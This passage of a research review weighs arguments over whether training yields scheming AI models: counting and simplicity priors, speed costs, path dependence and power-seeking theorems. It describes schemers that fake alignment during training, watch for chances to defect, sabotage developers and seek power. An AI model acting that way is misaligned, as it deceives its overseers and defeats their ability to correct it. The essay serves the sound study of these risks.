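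Carlsmith's argument allows for selection by counting only the policies that get a high score. This makes it more careful than pointing out that most conceivable goals are bad, which leaves out selection. Most arrangements of car parts aren't a car, but factories still build cars because they don't arrange the parts at random. The second step of Carlsmith's argument could still fail. For example, training might keep changing the goal of a model that plays along with training, in which case playing along would not protect the goal.

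Carlsmith calls the direct move from step 3 to step 4 the *strict counting argument* and does not rely on it. The argument assumes that SGD is equally likely to select any high-scoring model, but schemers and non-schemers differ in ways that might affect which one SGD selects. Similarly, a city may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but a resident who prefers Mexican food will often eat at a Mexican restaurant.

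The gap is easy to see in terms of prior mass. Let $K_S$ be the number of goals that would make a model a high-scoring schemer, and let $m_S$ be the average prior mass of the policies that pursue one such goal. Define $K_N$ and $m_N$ in the same way for high-scoring non-schemers. Guess and check then returns a schemer with odds of

$$\frac{p_S}{p_N} = \frac{K_S}{K_N}\cdot\frac{m_S}{m_N}.$$

Counting goals gives only the first ratio. If there are a million schemer goals for every non-schemer goal, but the policies for each schemer goal are a billion times rarer, a non-schemer is still a thousand times more likely than a schemer. The strict argument uses 1 for the second ratio without a measurement to support it. For SGD, the mass of each class would have to be the probability that a training run ends in that class, which is even harder to know.

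Carlsmith also gives an example of how selection could overcome a very lopsided count. Suppose there are $2^{100}$ schemer goals for every non-schemer goal, and each step of gradient descent can halve the remaining possibilities. A hundred such steps could offset the count, and a large training run may have more than a million. But this works only if the steps remove schemers in particular. If schemers and non-schemers always earn the same score, halving the possibilities removes both in equal proportion and leaves the ratio at $2^{100}$. Carlsmith hopes that scheming makes a model perform somewhat worse, because the model has to spend effort planning and looking for chances to defect.

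Carlsmith accepts the version called the *hazy counting argument*. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so without a good reason to think that training avoids them all, the possibility deserves substantial weight. The number of goals that could lead to scheming matters because it makes the scheming hypothesis less contrived. Carlsmith would give less weight to the possibility that a model plays along because it wants its developers to get a pay rise. He calls the argument unprincipled and informal, and it can't produce a probability such as 25% by itself.

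### The same reasoning applied to memorisation

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning implies that SGD should produce networks that memorise their training data and fail on everything else, which is known to be false. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that merely fits its training examples can do anything on other inputs, so there are far more functions of the second kind.

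One example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 worked problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so about $10^{430,096,561}$ functions fit the training problems. Fewer than one in $10^{180,000,000}$ of these functions gets even half of the other problems right, yet the trained network generalised. The count also suggests that wider networks should do worse, because they can express more functions, but in practice they usually do better.

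Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can express functions that fit the training data but generalize poorly. The researchers added a term to the loss that rewarded mistakes on held-out data, and found networks with near-perfect accuracy on the training set that did little better than chance on new examples. Ordinary SGD instead found a network that got 98.5% of new examples right, even though many of the bad networks were close to it in parameter space.

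This is a decisive objection to any argument that treats all functions with a good training score as equally likely, but it doesn't show that schemers are rare. A network that memorises its training data is incompetent on new inputs, while a schemer is competent everywhere and pursues the same goal throughout. Carlsmith replied that a schemer doesn't obviously lack whatever property makes SGD prefer networks that generalise. The addition experiment shows that the mass per function in the formula can vary enormously, but it doesn't give the ratio $m_S/m_N$.

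### Dividing up the possibilities

Belrose and Pope trace the error to the *principle of indifference*, the rule that outcomes should be given equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The rule works for the six faces of a die because manufacturers make dice to land on each face equally often. Applying it to every orientation a die could have in space would imply that dice often come to rest on a corner, and applying it to the two possibilities "it happens" and "it doesn't" would give every event a probability of 50%.

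*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circle, and someone draws a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The question is how likely the chord is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

- Joining two random points on the circle gives a probability of 1/3.
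- Picking a random point along a radius, and drawing the chord through it at right angles to the radius, gives 1/2.
- Picking a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint gives 1/4.

Each method of choosing a random chord spreads probability evenly over a different quantity, and the question gives no reason to prefer one method. The goals of an AI system are even less clearly defined than chords. Someone could count the sentences that describe goals, the states of the world that would satisfy them, or the parameter settings that produce them, and there is no reason to expect these counts to give the same proportions.

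A commenter objected that almost any reasonable way of dividing up the possibilities would leave very little room for goals that are friendly to humans. If so, the choice of method would affect how strongly counting supports misalignment, but not whether it does. The post's author replied that this was another counting argument, this time about ways of counting. By analogy, perhaps only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse produce one with legs, yet evolution has produced clever animals with legs without great difficulty. The author still accepts that counting provides some evidence, but considers it weaker the less the count reflects how developers actually train systems.

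The prior mass of a class of policies does not depend on how finely we divide it. If we split one goal into ten narrower ones, the number of goals $K$ rises and the average mass per goal $m$ falls by the same factor, so their product is unchanged. A network's architecture and a distribution over its parameters determine the probability of each class. Estimating these probabilities therefore requires facts about networks, and ignorance alone is not enough.

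To save the principle of indifference, the philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed applying it only to variables that explain the others. This could justify counting goals but not functions, if a network had a separate "goal slot" whose contents explained its behaviour. Belrose and Pope think such networks are unlikely, because a general engine that could pursue any goal would have to keep a lot of information that is useless for its current task, and because networks trained as a whole for one task usually do better than networks built from reusable parts. In their view, a network learns many habits that depend on context, and describing it as having goals is a convenient way to summarise the resulting behaviour.

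They add that even an explicit objective inside a system may be a poor guide to what the system does. In their example, a hospital planner asks a language model for $N$ plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. When $N$ is very large, they expect the planner to choose a plan that fools the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than a plot to blackmail the management into cancelling surgery. The outcome depends on which plans the language model tends to produce and on the classifier's mistakes, much as best-of-$N$ search over policies depends on the prior and on errors in the score.

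Carlsmith replied that people do seem to act on explicit goals. For example, someone buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there and have worked out that the flight will take them. If an AI system plans in this way, its goals explain its behaviour as well as a person's goals do. This is a good reason to take such a system's goals seriously, but it doesn't make all goals equally likely.

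### What to count instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who has argued that scheming is likely, replied that Belrose and Pope were wrong to treat his argument as a count of functions. Many parameter settings can compute the same function, and simpler functions tend to have more such settings.

Suppose, for illustration, that every computer program is 100 bits long. A rule that takes 20 bits to write leaves 80 bits free, so $2^{80}$ programs compute it. A table of memorised answers that takes 90 bits leaves only 10 free, so each table has $2^{10}$ programs. Even if there are $2^{40}$ such tables, about a trillion, the programs for the rule outnumber the programs for all the tables by about a billion to one. Counting programs therefore predicts that a random program that fits the data will generalise, so the comparison with memorisation is no longer an objection to the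 counting argument.

Belrose answered that the argument for scheming then needs a new premise, that more parameter settings would produce schemers. This is an empirical claim that could easily be false, and the reasons for thinking there might be more schemer goals than other goals don't clearly support it. Hubinger agreed that the best prior would be close to that of real networks, and that it is hard to connect such a prior with something as complex as deception. His reply corrects what the argument should count but doesn't provide an estimate.

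Hubinger also spoke of counting algorithms. Belrose doubted that there is always a fact about which algorithm a network implements, beyond its parameters and the function it computes. Where there is no such fact, two people could examine the same network and disagree about whether it contains a scheming algorithm, and neither could be shown to be right.

One way to avoid this problem is to define the dangerous class by behaviour on every possible input, including inputs that offer a real chance to seize power. Each parameter setting then either belongs to the class or doesn't, whatever algorithm it implements. The class would include some policies that seize power for reasons other than scheming, but this hardly matters for safety. Its prior mass would be well defined but very hard to estimate, because developers may be unable to construct the inputs that matter most.

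The argument continued on LessWrong after the release of GPT-5 in 2025. Zack Davis, who had found Belrose and Pope's central point important, asked what a correct version of the goal-counting argument would look like. Steven Byrnes replied that counting and simplicity are two descriptions of the same thing. Fixing a program's goal as "helpfulness" uses bits that aren't needed if the program takes its goal from whatever random values are in memory, so there are many more programs of the second kind. Almost any such goal would lead a sufficiently capable system to behave well in training.

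Byrnes assumed a system that can already deceive and plan far ahead. He accepted that counting is evidence against a random network having those abilities, but thought it irrelevant once developers have trained a system that has them. This is a reasonable way to narrow the question, because if every policy under consideration can plan and deceive, scheming requires less extra machinery, and $m_S/m_N$ may not be so small. But the assumption doesn't settle whether training gives a network a goal from leftover random values or builds the goal and the planning ability together.

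Davis pointed to the coin game, where the agent learned to go to the coin after researchers placed it randomly in only a couple of percent of the training levels, even though a vast number of strange policies would also have fitted those levels. Another commenter replied that counting is still legitimate if each policy is weighted by its probability. Davis wondered what the counting then added. With the right weights, the calculation compares $p_S$ with $p_N$, and the large number of possible goals doesn't determine which is larger.

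### How much weight the hazy version deserves

Belrose and Pope think their objection also defeats the hazy argument. There are many ways for a network to memorise its training data and still score well, so the same reasoning would have given memorisation substantial weight, but it turned out not to happen. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Carlsmith answered that it was reasonable to take memorisation seriously before the evidence came in. Suppose we know only that Bob ate out on Saturday in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. A Chinese restaurant is a sensible guess. Learning that Bob played golf last week, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, wouldn't tell us much about where he ate. Critics of indifference also need some other way to handle cases like a town where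 one of the thousand residents is a murderer and there are no clues. Nearly everyone would give any particular resident a low probability of being the murderer.

He added that evidence about what SGD actually favours would be much more useful than a debate about indifference, and could quickly outweigh any count. That seems right for both sides. Refuting an argument for scheming removes one reason to expect it, but justifying a figure as low as 0.1% requires evidence that training avoids schemers. Belrose and Pope briefly mention some, such as the tendency of networks to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rates this route to a deceptive system anywhere from very unlikely to plausible, depending on the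 model's inductive biases and how developers deploy it.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, agrees with Belrose and Pope about counting, and also argues that some of the field's founding texts rest on confusions about machine learning. For example, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* describes reinforcement learning as typically creating a system that seeks to maximise a reward signal. Turner notes that in modern methods, the reward controls how strongly each piece of experience changes the parameters. Whether the resulting system seeks reward is a separate question, and the word "reward" makes that easy to overlook. He also warns against basing laws on the expectation that schemers will appear by accident.

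Turner's conclusion is limited to language models that learn from text and then receive light training on human preferences. He explicitly excluded systems trained as autonomous agents. When a commenter described long reinforcement learning on varied tasks, scored by results, Turner replied that this could be a very bad idea and might well produce agents with broad aims. Developers now routinely use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, so his reassurance applies to less of current practice than it did in 2024.

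### Permuting goals

Turner has also described two of his own papers as irrelevant counting arguments. They contain theorems about why agents with very different goals would seek power, meaning the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) shows that in many environments, the best policy for most reward functions tends to keep options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to agents that do not choose perfectly.

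Their simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. Suppose an agent values the three outcomes at 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and picks the one it values most. There are six possible orders:

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
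| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Pac-Man stays alive in four of the six goals. Swapping the ghost's value with the cherry's or the apple's turns any goal that favours death into one that favours survival.

The theorem generalises this. Take a decision-making procedure with an adjustable setting $\theta$, such as a reward function. (In the theorem, $\theta$ is an input to the procedure and need not be the parameters of a network.) Let $f(A\mid\theta)$ be the probability that the procedure picks an outcome in the set $A$, here the ghost, and $f(B\mid\theta)$ the probability that it picks one in $B$, here the fruit. The procedure is *retargetable* from $A$ to $B$ in $n$ ways if $n$ different permutations turn every setting that favours $A$ into one that favours $B$, and all the resulting settings are distinct. Then, among all the permuted versions of any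 setting,

$$\#\{\theta' : f(B\mid\theta') > f(A\mid\theta')\} \;\ge\; n \cdot \#\{\theta' : f(A\mid\theta') > f(B\mid\theta')\}.$$

The proof matches each setting that favours $A$ with $n$ settings of its own that favour $B$. In the Pac-Man example, $n$ is 2.

A procedure can be retargetable without being a perfect optimiser. Even one that ignores its setting and picks one of the three outcomes at random counts, because it favours the fruit under every setting. One that always chose the ghost would not count. Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game with many rooms. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so most reward functions over the final screen favour leaving. The gradient-based method DQN explored too poorly to learn to leave that room under any of the rewards they considered, so it was not retargetable in this way.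 Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones will therefore tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world.

But a result that holds for most settings isn't necessarily likely under training. The four in six becomes a probability of two thirds only if all six orders are equally likely, and developers don't choose rewards at random. If they reward Pac-Man for dying, a procedure that picks the most valued outcome will produce a Pac-Man that dies. The developers' choice of reward matters more when the training method responds to the reward more reliably.

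A counting argument can still hold when the probabilities are somewhat unequal. If no permuted version of a setting is more than $r$ times as likely as another, then settings that favour $B$ are at least $n/r$ times as likely as settings that favour $A$. For Pac-Man, a bias of just over two to one is enough to remove the guarantee. A larger $n$ allows for more bias, but the theorem doesn't determine how large $r$ is for goals produced by training. The addition experiment shows that SGD can reach a result even when the count against it has more than a hundred million digits.

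*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) makes a similar objection with a human example. A man who would help an old woman across the street rather than rob her doesn't have those preferences by luck. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more permutations of his preferences that favour crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime.

Thorstad also shows that the theorem's result depends on how the environment is described. In a typical model, an agent that shuts down stays in a single state forever, so most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad then replaces that state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. A sensible agent might regard all the Dreamland states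 as equivalent to being switched off, but if so, the number of states was not a good guide to its choice in the original model either. This is the same problem with the principle of indifference that arose in the chord example.

Thorstad also argues that a superintelligent system would not need anything close to perfect moral learning to see that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. This is less convincing as a reply to worries about scheming, which are about whether training makes a system care about morality. A schemer could understand human morality very well and still not act on it.

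*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a more modest version of the claim about power. Tarsney uses random goals as a formal model of ignorance, in which every assignment of values to outcomes is as likely as any permutation of it. He proves that if one option lets an agent do everything another would and more, an agent with such goals is more likely than not to choose the first. Real choices rarely look like this, because most actions open some possibilities and close others. He also proves that no general measure of power can rank every pair of options without information about the agent's goals.

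The prediction becomes more useful for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, because such power would give it almost everything the alternatives offer. The prediction would apply to a trained model if training left the model's goals close to random in Tarsney's sense. He thinks it is unclear how hard it will be for developers to train away such default tendencies.

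## Arguments from simplicity and from the path of training

Counting goals gives every goal the same weight, but random parameters may produce simple goals more often than complicated ones. Suppose random parameters get each bit of a goal's specification right half the time. A goal that takes $k$ more bits to specify than another then has $2^{-k}$ times the other's prior mass.

### Weighing goals by their length

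If there are $K$ rival goals, each $k$ bits longer than the intended one, their combined mass relative to the intended goal is

$$K \cdot 2^{-k}.$$

For 1,000 rivals that are each 15 bits longer, this comes to 1,000/32,768, or about 3%. The rivals outnumber the intended goal by a thousand to one, but guess and check would still return the intended goal 97% of the time. Other numbers give very different answers:

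| Rival goals | Extra bits each | Combined mass, relative to the intended goal | Chance that guess and check returns a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.98 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 15 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 15 | 31 | 97% |

An error of five bits changes the odds by a factor of 32, and researchers cannot measure the length of a goal in a large network that precisely.

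The number of rivals also tends to grow with their length, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible descriptions. If the number of high-scoring goals doubles too, each length adds as much total probability as the one before, so the simplicity bias doesn't make longer goals less likely as a group. This can't continue indefinitely, since probabilities add up to one. Memorising the training data takes many bits, as in the example of 100-bit programs, but a schemer's goal can be almost anything. A bias that makes memorisation very unlikely might therefore barely affect schemers.

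It also matters what "simple" means. Carlsmith distinguishes the length of the program that someone would need to rewrite a network's algorithm from the number of parameters the network itself uses for it. Some people simply call a policy simple if it has a high prior probability, which makes the halving rule true by definition and therefore useless as evidence. A result called the Levin bound gives the rule some support:

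$$p(f) \le 2^{-K(f) + O(1)}.$$

Here $p(f)$ is the probability that random parameters compute the function $f$, $K(f)$ is the length of the shortest program for it, and $O(1)$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $f$. The bound is only an upper limit on $p(f)$, so a simple function can still be rare. A constant of 20 bits would also outweigh the 15-bit difference in the example. Carlsmith suspects that the bound is close to trivial and finds experiments on real networks more informative.

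Random networks seem to favour simple functions, but goals may be different. A bias towards simple patterns helps a network predict the world because many real patterns are simple, but there is no true goal for it to discover. If repeated training runs on data that fitted several goals equally well produced goals with long descriptions as often as goals with short ones, that would be evidence against applying the halving rule to goals.

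### Whether a schemer's goal is simpler

In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) argues that simplicity favours schemers. He imagines a model made up of a world model, a procedure for finding good actions, and a goal. Every capable policy needs much the same world model and procedure, so the difference in simplicity comes from the goal.

A policy that holds the developers' goal as its own has to specify the whole goal. A policy that tries to find out and do what the developers want needs a reliable way to identify their wishes. A schemer needs only the simplest long-term goal available, because it can work out the developers' wishes from its world model and follow them as a means to its own end. The more complicated the developers' goal, the larger the schemer's advantage.

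Carlsmith accepts that schemers have a simplicity advantage but thinks it is tiny. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters, so a schemer that left honesty out of its goal would save at most a millionth of the network. Even that overstates the saving, because a schemer has to understand honesty anyway in order to fake it. It saves only the parameters its goal would need to refer to honesty, a concept its world model already contains.

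To estimate how many parameters a schemer's simpler goal could save, Carlsmith imagines a numbered list of concepts, with "pleasure" at position 15 and the Japanese aesthetic idea of *wabi-sabi* at position 125,355. A goal that refers to a concept by its number needs a few more bits for *wabi-sabi* than for pleasure. With $2^{50}$ concepts on the list, an efficient code needs about 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, the simplest schemer would save at most about 50 parameters, or one in 20 billion for a model with a trillion parameters.

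A schemer's saving of 50 bits is negligible if simplicity matters because it frees parameters for other work, which is the version of the argument that Carlsmith finds most convincing. Under the halving rule, where each extra bit halves a model's prior probability, the same saving multiplies the schemer's prior mass by about $10^{15}$. But a schemer may also need extra parameters to reason about when to play along and when to defect. If these take 50 bits to specify, the advantage disappears even under the halving rule.

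The simplicity argument also has an odd implication. If training strongly favours simple goals and the path it takes doesn't matter, a schemer should end up with about the simplest possible long-term goal. Carlsmith's example is a model that wants to maximise hydrogen, although its training was all about gold coins. Finding schemers whose goals were recognisable distortions of what training had rewarded would count against the argument. Training might make familiar concepts simpler for a model to refer to, which could explain such goals, but it would also make the intended goal simpler.

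### What the extra reasoning costs

A schemer has to work out that good behaviour now will bring it power later, and it has to keep checking whether it is time to defect. Carlsmith thinks this checking could be hard, at least for systems only somewhat better than humans, because developers can set traps and control much of what the model sees. Sabotaging the developers' work in the meantime would take still more effort, though a schemer could choose not to sabotage it.

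Carlsmith makes a rough estimate for a network with 1,000 layers that performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If deciding to play along with training takes ten steps, it uses about 0.1% of the computation available for earning reward. The simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters. He concludes that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning probably outweighs the advantage of the simpler goal, but that both could easily be too small to matter. Choices such as when to stop training might matter more.

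The comparison is loose because one percentage is of computation and the other is of parameters. Under guess and check, extra computation doesn't reduce a policy's prior mass. It matters only if it lowers the score or if the reasoning can't fit into the network. The speed argument therefore needs a training process that puts the model under enough pressure for a 0.1% loss to matter.

Hubinger agrees that schemers are slower but doubts that developers can exploit this. In a translation experiment he cites, the smallest networks that could fit the training data did worst on new data. He infers that a strong preference for fast algorithms would make models less capable. The evidence is indirect, since making a network smaller removes parameters as well as computation.

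Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, weaken the estimate further. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* (2025) points out that models such as DeepSeek-R1 have plenty of room to think about taking power. It predicts, with 75% confidence, that if such a model began training with a habit of scheming at the start of each chain of thought, a similar amount of reinforcement learning wouldn't remove the habit, even with a mild penalty for length. If an experiment confirmed this, the speed argument would be much weaker.

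A schemer might also lose computation that it never uses in training. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, notes that a schemer needs some computation that makes it stop pursuing reward when another strategy would serve its goal better. If that situation never arises in training, the computation does not increase reward and may degrade, leaving a model that pursues reward for its own sake. Researchers could test this by training a deliberately built schemer for longer and checking whether it would still defect.

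### Whether training favours search

Hubinger's three-part model assumes that training produces a policy that searches for ways to achieve a goal. The usual argument for this assumption is that search is compact, because a network can store an objective and a method for finding good responses instead of storing a good response to every situation.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) objects that the shortest program is often extremely slow. For example, a very short program can sort a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order. A network trained by gradient descent has a fixed amount of computation per input, perhaps 50 sequential steps, and limited memory for intermediate results. Comparing many candidates takes up computation that good heuristics could use better. The post allows for exceptions such as randomised mazes, which have few regularities to exploit.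 According to the post, evolution had more reason to favour compact programs, because a genome has little room to specify a brain.

In the comments, John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that search needn't mean listing possible actions and evaluating each one. People solve hard problems by breaking them into parts and drawing analogies, and a network could learn similarly general methods. The post's author would not call this very search-like, since people evaluate only a few dozen possibilities directly. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as search. The argument about scheming depends on whether a network can take almost any objective and find a way to achieve it, by whatever method.

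Researchers could test these two views by trying to change a network's objective. If changing one internal representation made the network competently pursue a new objective, that would be evidence against the view that it is only a bundle of heuristics. Having to change hundreds of unrelated circuits would instead be evidence against the three-part model. Reasoning models complicate the dispute because they can compare plans in writing over thousands of steps, so the limit of 50 steps no longer applies to the system as a whole.

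### High and low path dependence

The simplicity and speed arguments compare finished policies, but SGD reaches a policy by small steps. Hubinger considers two extreme cases. With *low path dependence*, similar training runs end in essentially the same policy, whatever happens early on, and properties such as simplicity determine which one. With *high path dependence*, runs can end in very different policies, and the outcome depends on how long the path to each policy is and how much each step improves the score.

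There is evidence for both high and low path dependence. Researchers who fine-tuned many copies of BERT, an early language model, on the same data found that some copies generalised very differently from others. Reinforcement learning can also succeed in one run and fail in another with the same setup. On the other hand, some networks trained on arithmetic go a long time without learning the rule and then converge on the exact algorithm, a phenomenon called *grokking*. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence in 2022.

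He expects scheming in both cases. With low path dependence, he thinks simplicity will outweigh speed. With high path dependence, his argument starts from a model that has picked up rough *proxy goals*, such as going right in the coin game. Developers then train it on such varied situations that it can score well only if it understands exactly what they want. SGD could make the model do what it understands in three ways:

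- It could perfect the proxy goals before the model learns about its training. Hubinger thinks this order is unlikely, because early improvements come mostly from learning about the world.
- It could replace the proxies with a pointer to the developers' wishes. But the pointer may be slightly wrong, as when a duckling follows the first thing it sees instead of its mother, and correcting it may take many steps.
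- It could make the existing proxies long-term. The model would then have a reason to use everything it knows about the developers' wishes to score well, so that it could pursue its own goals later.

Hubinger considers the last route the shortest. Once the model is on it, changing its proxy goal no longer improves the score, so the goal stays roughly the same.

Hubinger measures in bits how strongly training favours schemers. At 10 bits, about one run in a thousand would avoid scheming, and modest extra pressure against scheming might be enough to prevent it. At 10,000 bits, developers might have to change the training process fundamentally. He doesn't know which figure is closer to the truth.

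Carlsmith is more hopeful if path dependence is low, because he thinks the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning outweighs the simplicity of its goal. He worries more that SGD could reach a schemer early and get stuck there, even if it would favour another policy in a direct comparison. Developers could get some evidence about path dependence by repeating a training run with different random seeds and testing the resulting models on unusual inputs. Different behaviour across the models would weaken arguments based only on finished policies, while similar behaviour despite different early goals would weaken arguments based on the path of training.

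### Behaviour the model never tries

Reinforcement learning adds another kind of path dependence, because it can strengthen only behaviour that the model produces. *The behavioral selection model* gives the example of a model that gets caught using a crude trick early in training and stops trying it. The model may then never discover a subtler version that would have earned more reward than honest work.

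*Physics of RL* (2026) puts this into a simple mathematical model. Let $p$ be the probability that the model reasons about how to get reward, $s_R$ its average reward when it does, and $s_L$ its average reward when it relies on skills specific to the task. Its overall average reward is

$$R = p\,s_R + (1-p)\,s_L.$$

If training adjusts the log-odds of $p$, which we can call $z$, the slope is

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial z} = p(1-p)(s_R - s_L).$$

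For the same difference in reward, the slope is about 250,000 times smaller when $p$ is one in a million than when it is one half. Meanwhile, the ordinary skills keep improving and may eliminate the difference in reward before reasoning about reward becomes common.

Varied training can change the outcome. If reasoning about reward carries over between tasks and the specific skills don't, every new task strengthens the habit of reasoning about reward. In the post's simulations, this habit became dominant once there were enough different tasks, and more tasks were needed when it started out rarer. The model behind the simulations leaves out a lot, and the post proposes testing it on small language models. If reasoning about reward carried over well but didn't become more common as developers added tasks, an important part of the model would be wrong.

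The starting point of language models may therefore be reassuring. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* argues that human text contains few people who work hard at maths problems as part of a secret plan. A few megabytes of transcripts can turn an ordinary language model into a reasoning model, which suggests that reinforcement learning adds little compared with earlier training on text. Largely for reasons like these, the post lowers its estimate of the chance of scheming from about 25% to 15% for the first systems that could greatly speed up safety research.

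A commenter answered that one OpenAI model had reasoned at great length about how its work would be graded, and that its reasoning became harder to read as training went on. The post's author replied that the examples came from tasks designed to provoke such behaviour. If reasoning in ordinary training also drifted far from human patterns, the starting point would offer less protection.

### A goal that forms early

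Carlsmith gives two accounts of how the path of training could lead to a schemer. In the first, the model acquires an ambitious long-term goal for reasons unrelated to scheming, perhaps because the goal correlates with good performance. The model later gains *situational awareness*, an understanding that it is an AI system in training. It realises that performing well in training will protect its goal, and training then no longer creates pressure to remove the goal.

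Carlsmith considers the first step, the appearance of such a goal, one of the weaker parts of the account. Curiosity or gaining resources may help within many training episodes, but this doesn't reward a model for pursuing them after an episode ends. Before the model has situational awareness, it also has no reason to hide its goals, so developers could give it chances to pursue power in ways that harm its task performance and penalise it when it takes them.

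Developers may not think of every goal worth testing, and they may not know when situational awareness begins. A model trained on a large amount of text already knows a lot about how developers train AI systems. Long-term goals could also appear later, particularly if developers train the model on long projects. Researchers could check this account by saving copies of a model throughout training and looking for long-term goals in them. The account would be much weaker if such goals rarely appeared, or if they kept changing after the model had started pretending to be aligned.

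### Scheming as the nearest goal

The second account doesn't require the model to already have a long-term goal when it gains situational awareness. At that point, the model is still pursuing an imperfect proxy, so its score could be higher. SGD then changes the proxy into the nearest goal that earns full reward. Because so many goals would lead to scheming, the nearest one may well be among them.

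A model that wants gold coins during the current episode might come to want them for all time. The change is easy to describe, but SGD can make it only if the small steps along the way raise the score. Suppose a model benefits from playing along with training only if it cares about what happens at least a month later. Extending its concern from ten minutes to eleven then brings no benefit and may distract it from the current task. The gradient then points away from scheming, even if a model that already schemed would score higher. Carlsmith considers this a fairly strong objection, though he can't rule out a smoother route through a space with so many dimensions.

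The intended goal may also be close to the model's current one. If a model has learned to collect round gold objects, training might more easily teach it to collect only coins than to collect round gold objects forever. There may be many more schemer goals nearby, but they all require the model to care about the distant future. If that change is difficult, having many such goals nearby doesn't make training much more likely to reach one. And if the model's behaviour comes from many habits about the current episode, redirecting all of them towards a distant goal would be harder than correcting a few.

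Researchers could test the objection by gradually lengthening the time horizon of a model's goal and measuring the score at each step. A steady rise would support the nearest-goal account. If the score stayed flat or fell before suddenly jumping, that would count against the account for SGD, although a search that makes larger random changes might still get past the flat or falling stretch.

### The order in which abilities appear

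In an entry for an essay contest on AI risk, Wheaton put the chance of this kind of deception below 1% for systems trained first on text and then with human feedback. A deceptive model would need four properties:

- It pursues goals in the world.
- Its goals extend beyond the current episode.
- It understands what its developers want.
- It has situational awareness.

Training on text teaches a model about following instructions and about ethics before it has much of a goal. Fine-tuning then only has to direct the model towards concepts it already has, rather than build a separate proxy. A model that aims at its best understanding of the developers' wishes can't be pretending to share them, even if that understanding is somewhat wrong. Further training would improve its understanding and its goal together.

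Wheaton adds that long-term goals and situational awareness help a model deceive only when it has both. A small increase in one without the other brings no extra reward, so their usefulness for deception does not lead SGD to produce them. But each could arise for other reasons. Developers want models that can carry out long projects, and such models work better if they understand their own situation.

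Hubinger and Wheaton both expect a model to understand its developers' wishes before it adopts them as its goal, but they draw opposite conclusions. Hubinger thinks the model already has proxy goals by then, and that making them long-term is the quickest way to use its new understanding. Wheaton thinks the understanding comes before any strong goal, so the intended goal is the easiest one to adopt. Researchers could check the order in copies of a model saved during training. Wheaton's argument would fail if strong goals unrelated to the developers' wishes regularly appeared before the model understood those wishes. If understanding regularly came first and the model then adopted the intended goal, Hubinger's route to scheming would look much less likely.

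Understanding what developers want does not keep a model aligned if the reward favours something else. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) reports that the misalignment of current models is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles an attempt to do well in training and evaluations. Wheaton estimated only the chance of deception in the service of a longer-term goal and set aside models that pursue reward for its own sake, so this finding does not directly contradict that estimate.

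## Experiments comparing random sampling with gradient descent in small networks

Guess and check returns each kind of policy in proportion to its prior mass. If SGD did the same, the formulas for random search would also predict the outcome of ordinary training. Researchers have tested whether it does, using networks small enough to sample at random or train thousands of times. They mostly used classification tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits, and counted a network as generalising well if it labelled new examples correctly.

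Much of this work concerns the *volume hypothesis*, the idea that networks generalise well across most of the volume of parameter space where they fit the training data. If this is true, almost any search that fits the data will find a network that generalises, unless the search is designed to find one that doesn't. The network's architecture would then matter much more than any special property of SGD.

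### From parameters to functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, at Oxford, began with untrained networks in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (2018). The *parameter-function map* takes each setting of a network's parameters to the function the network then computes. Many settings can compute the same function, so sampling parameters uniformly can produce some functions far more often than others.

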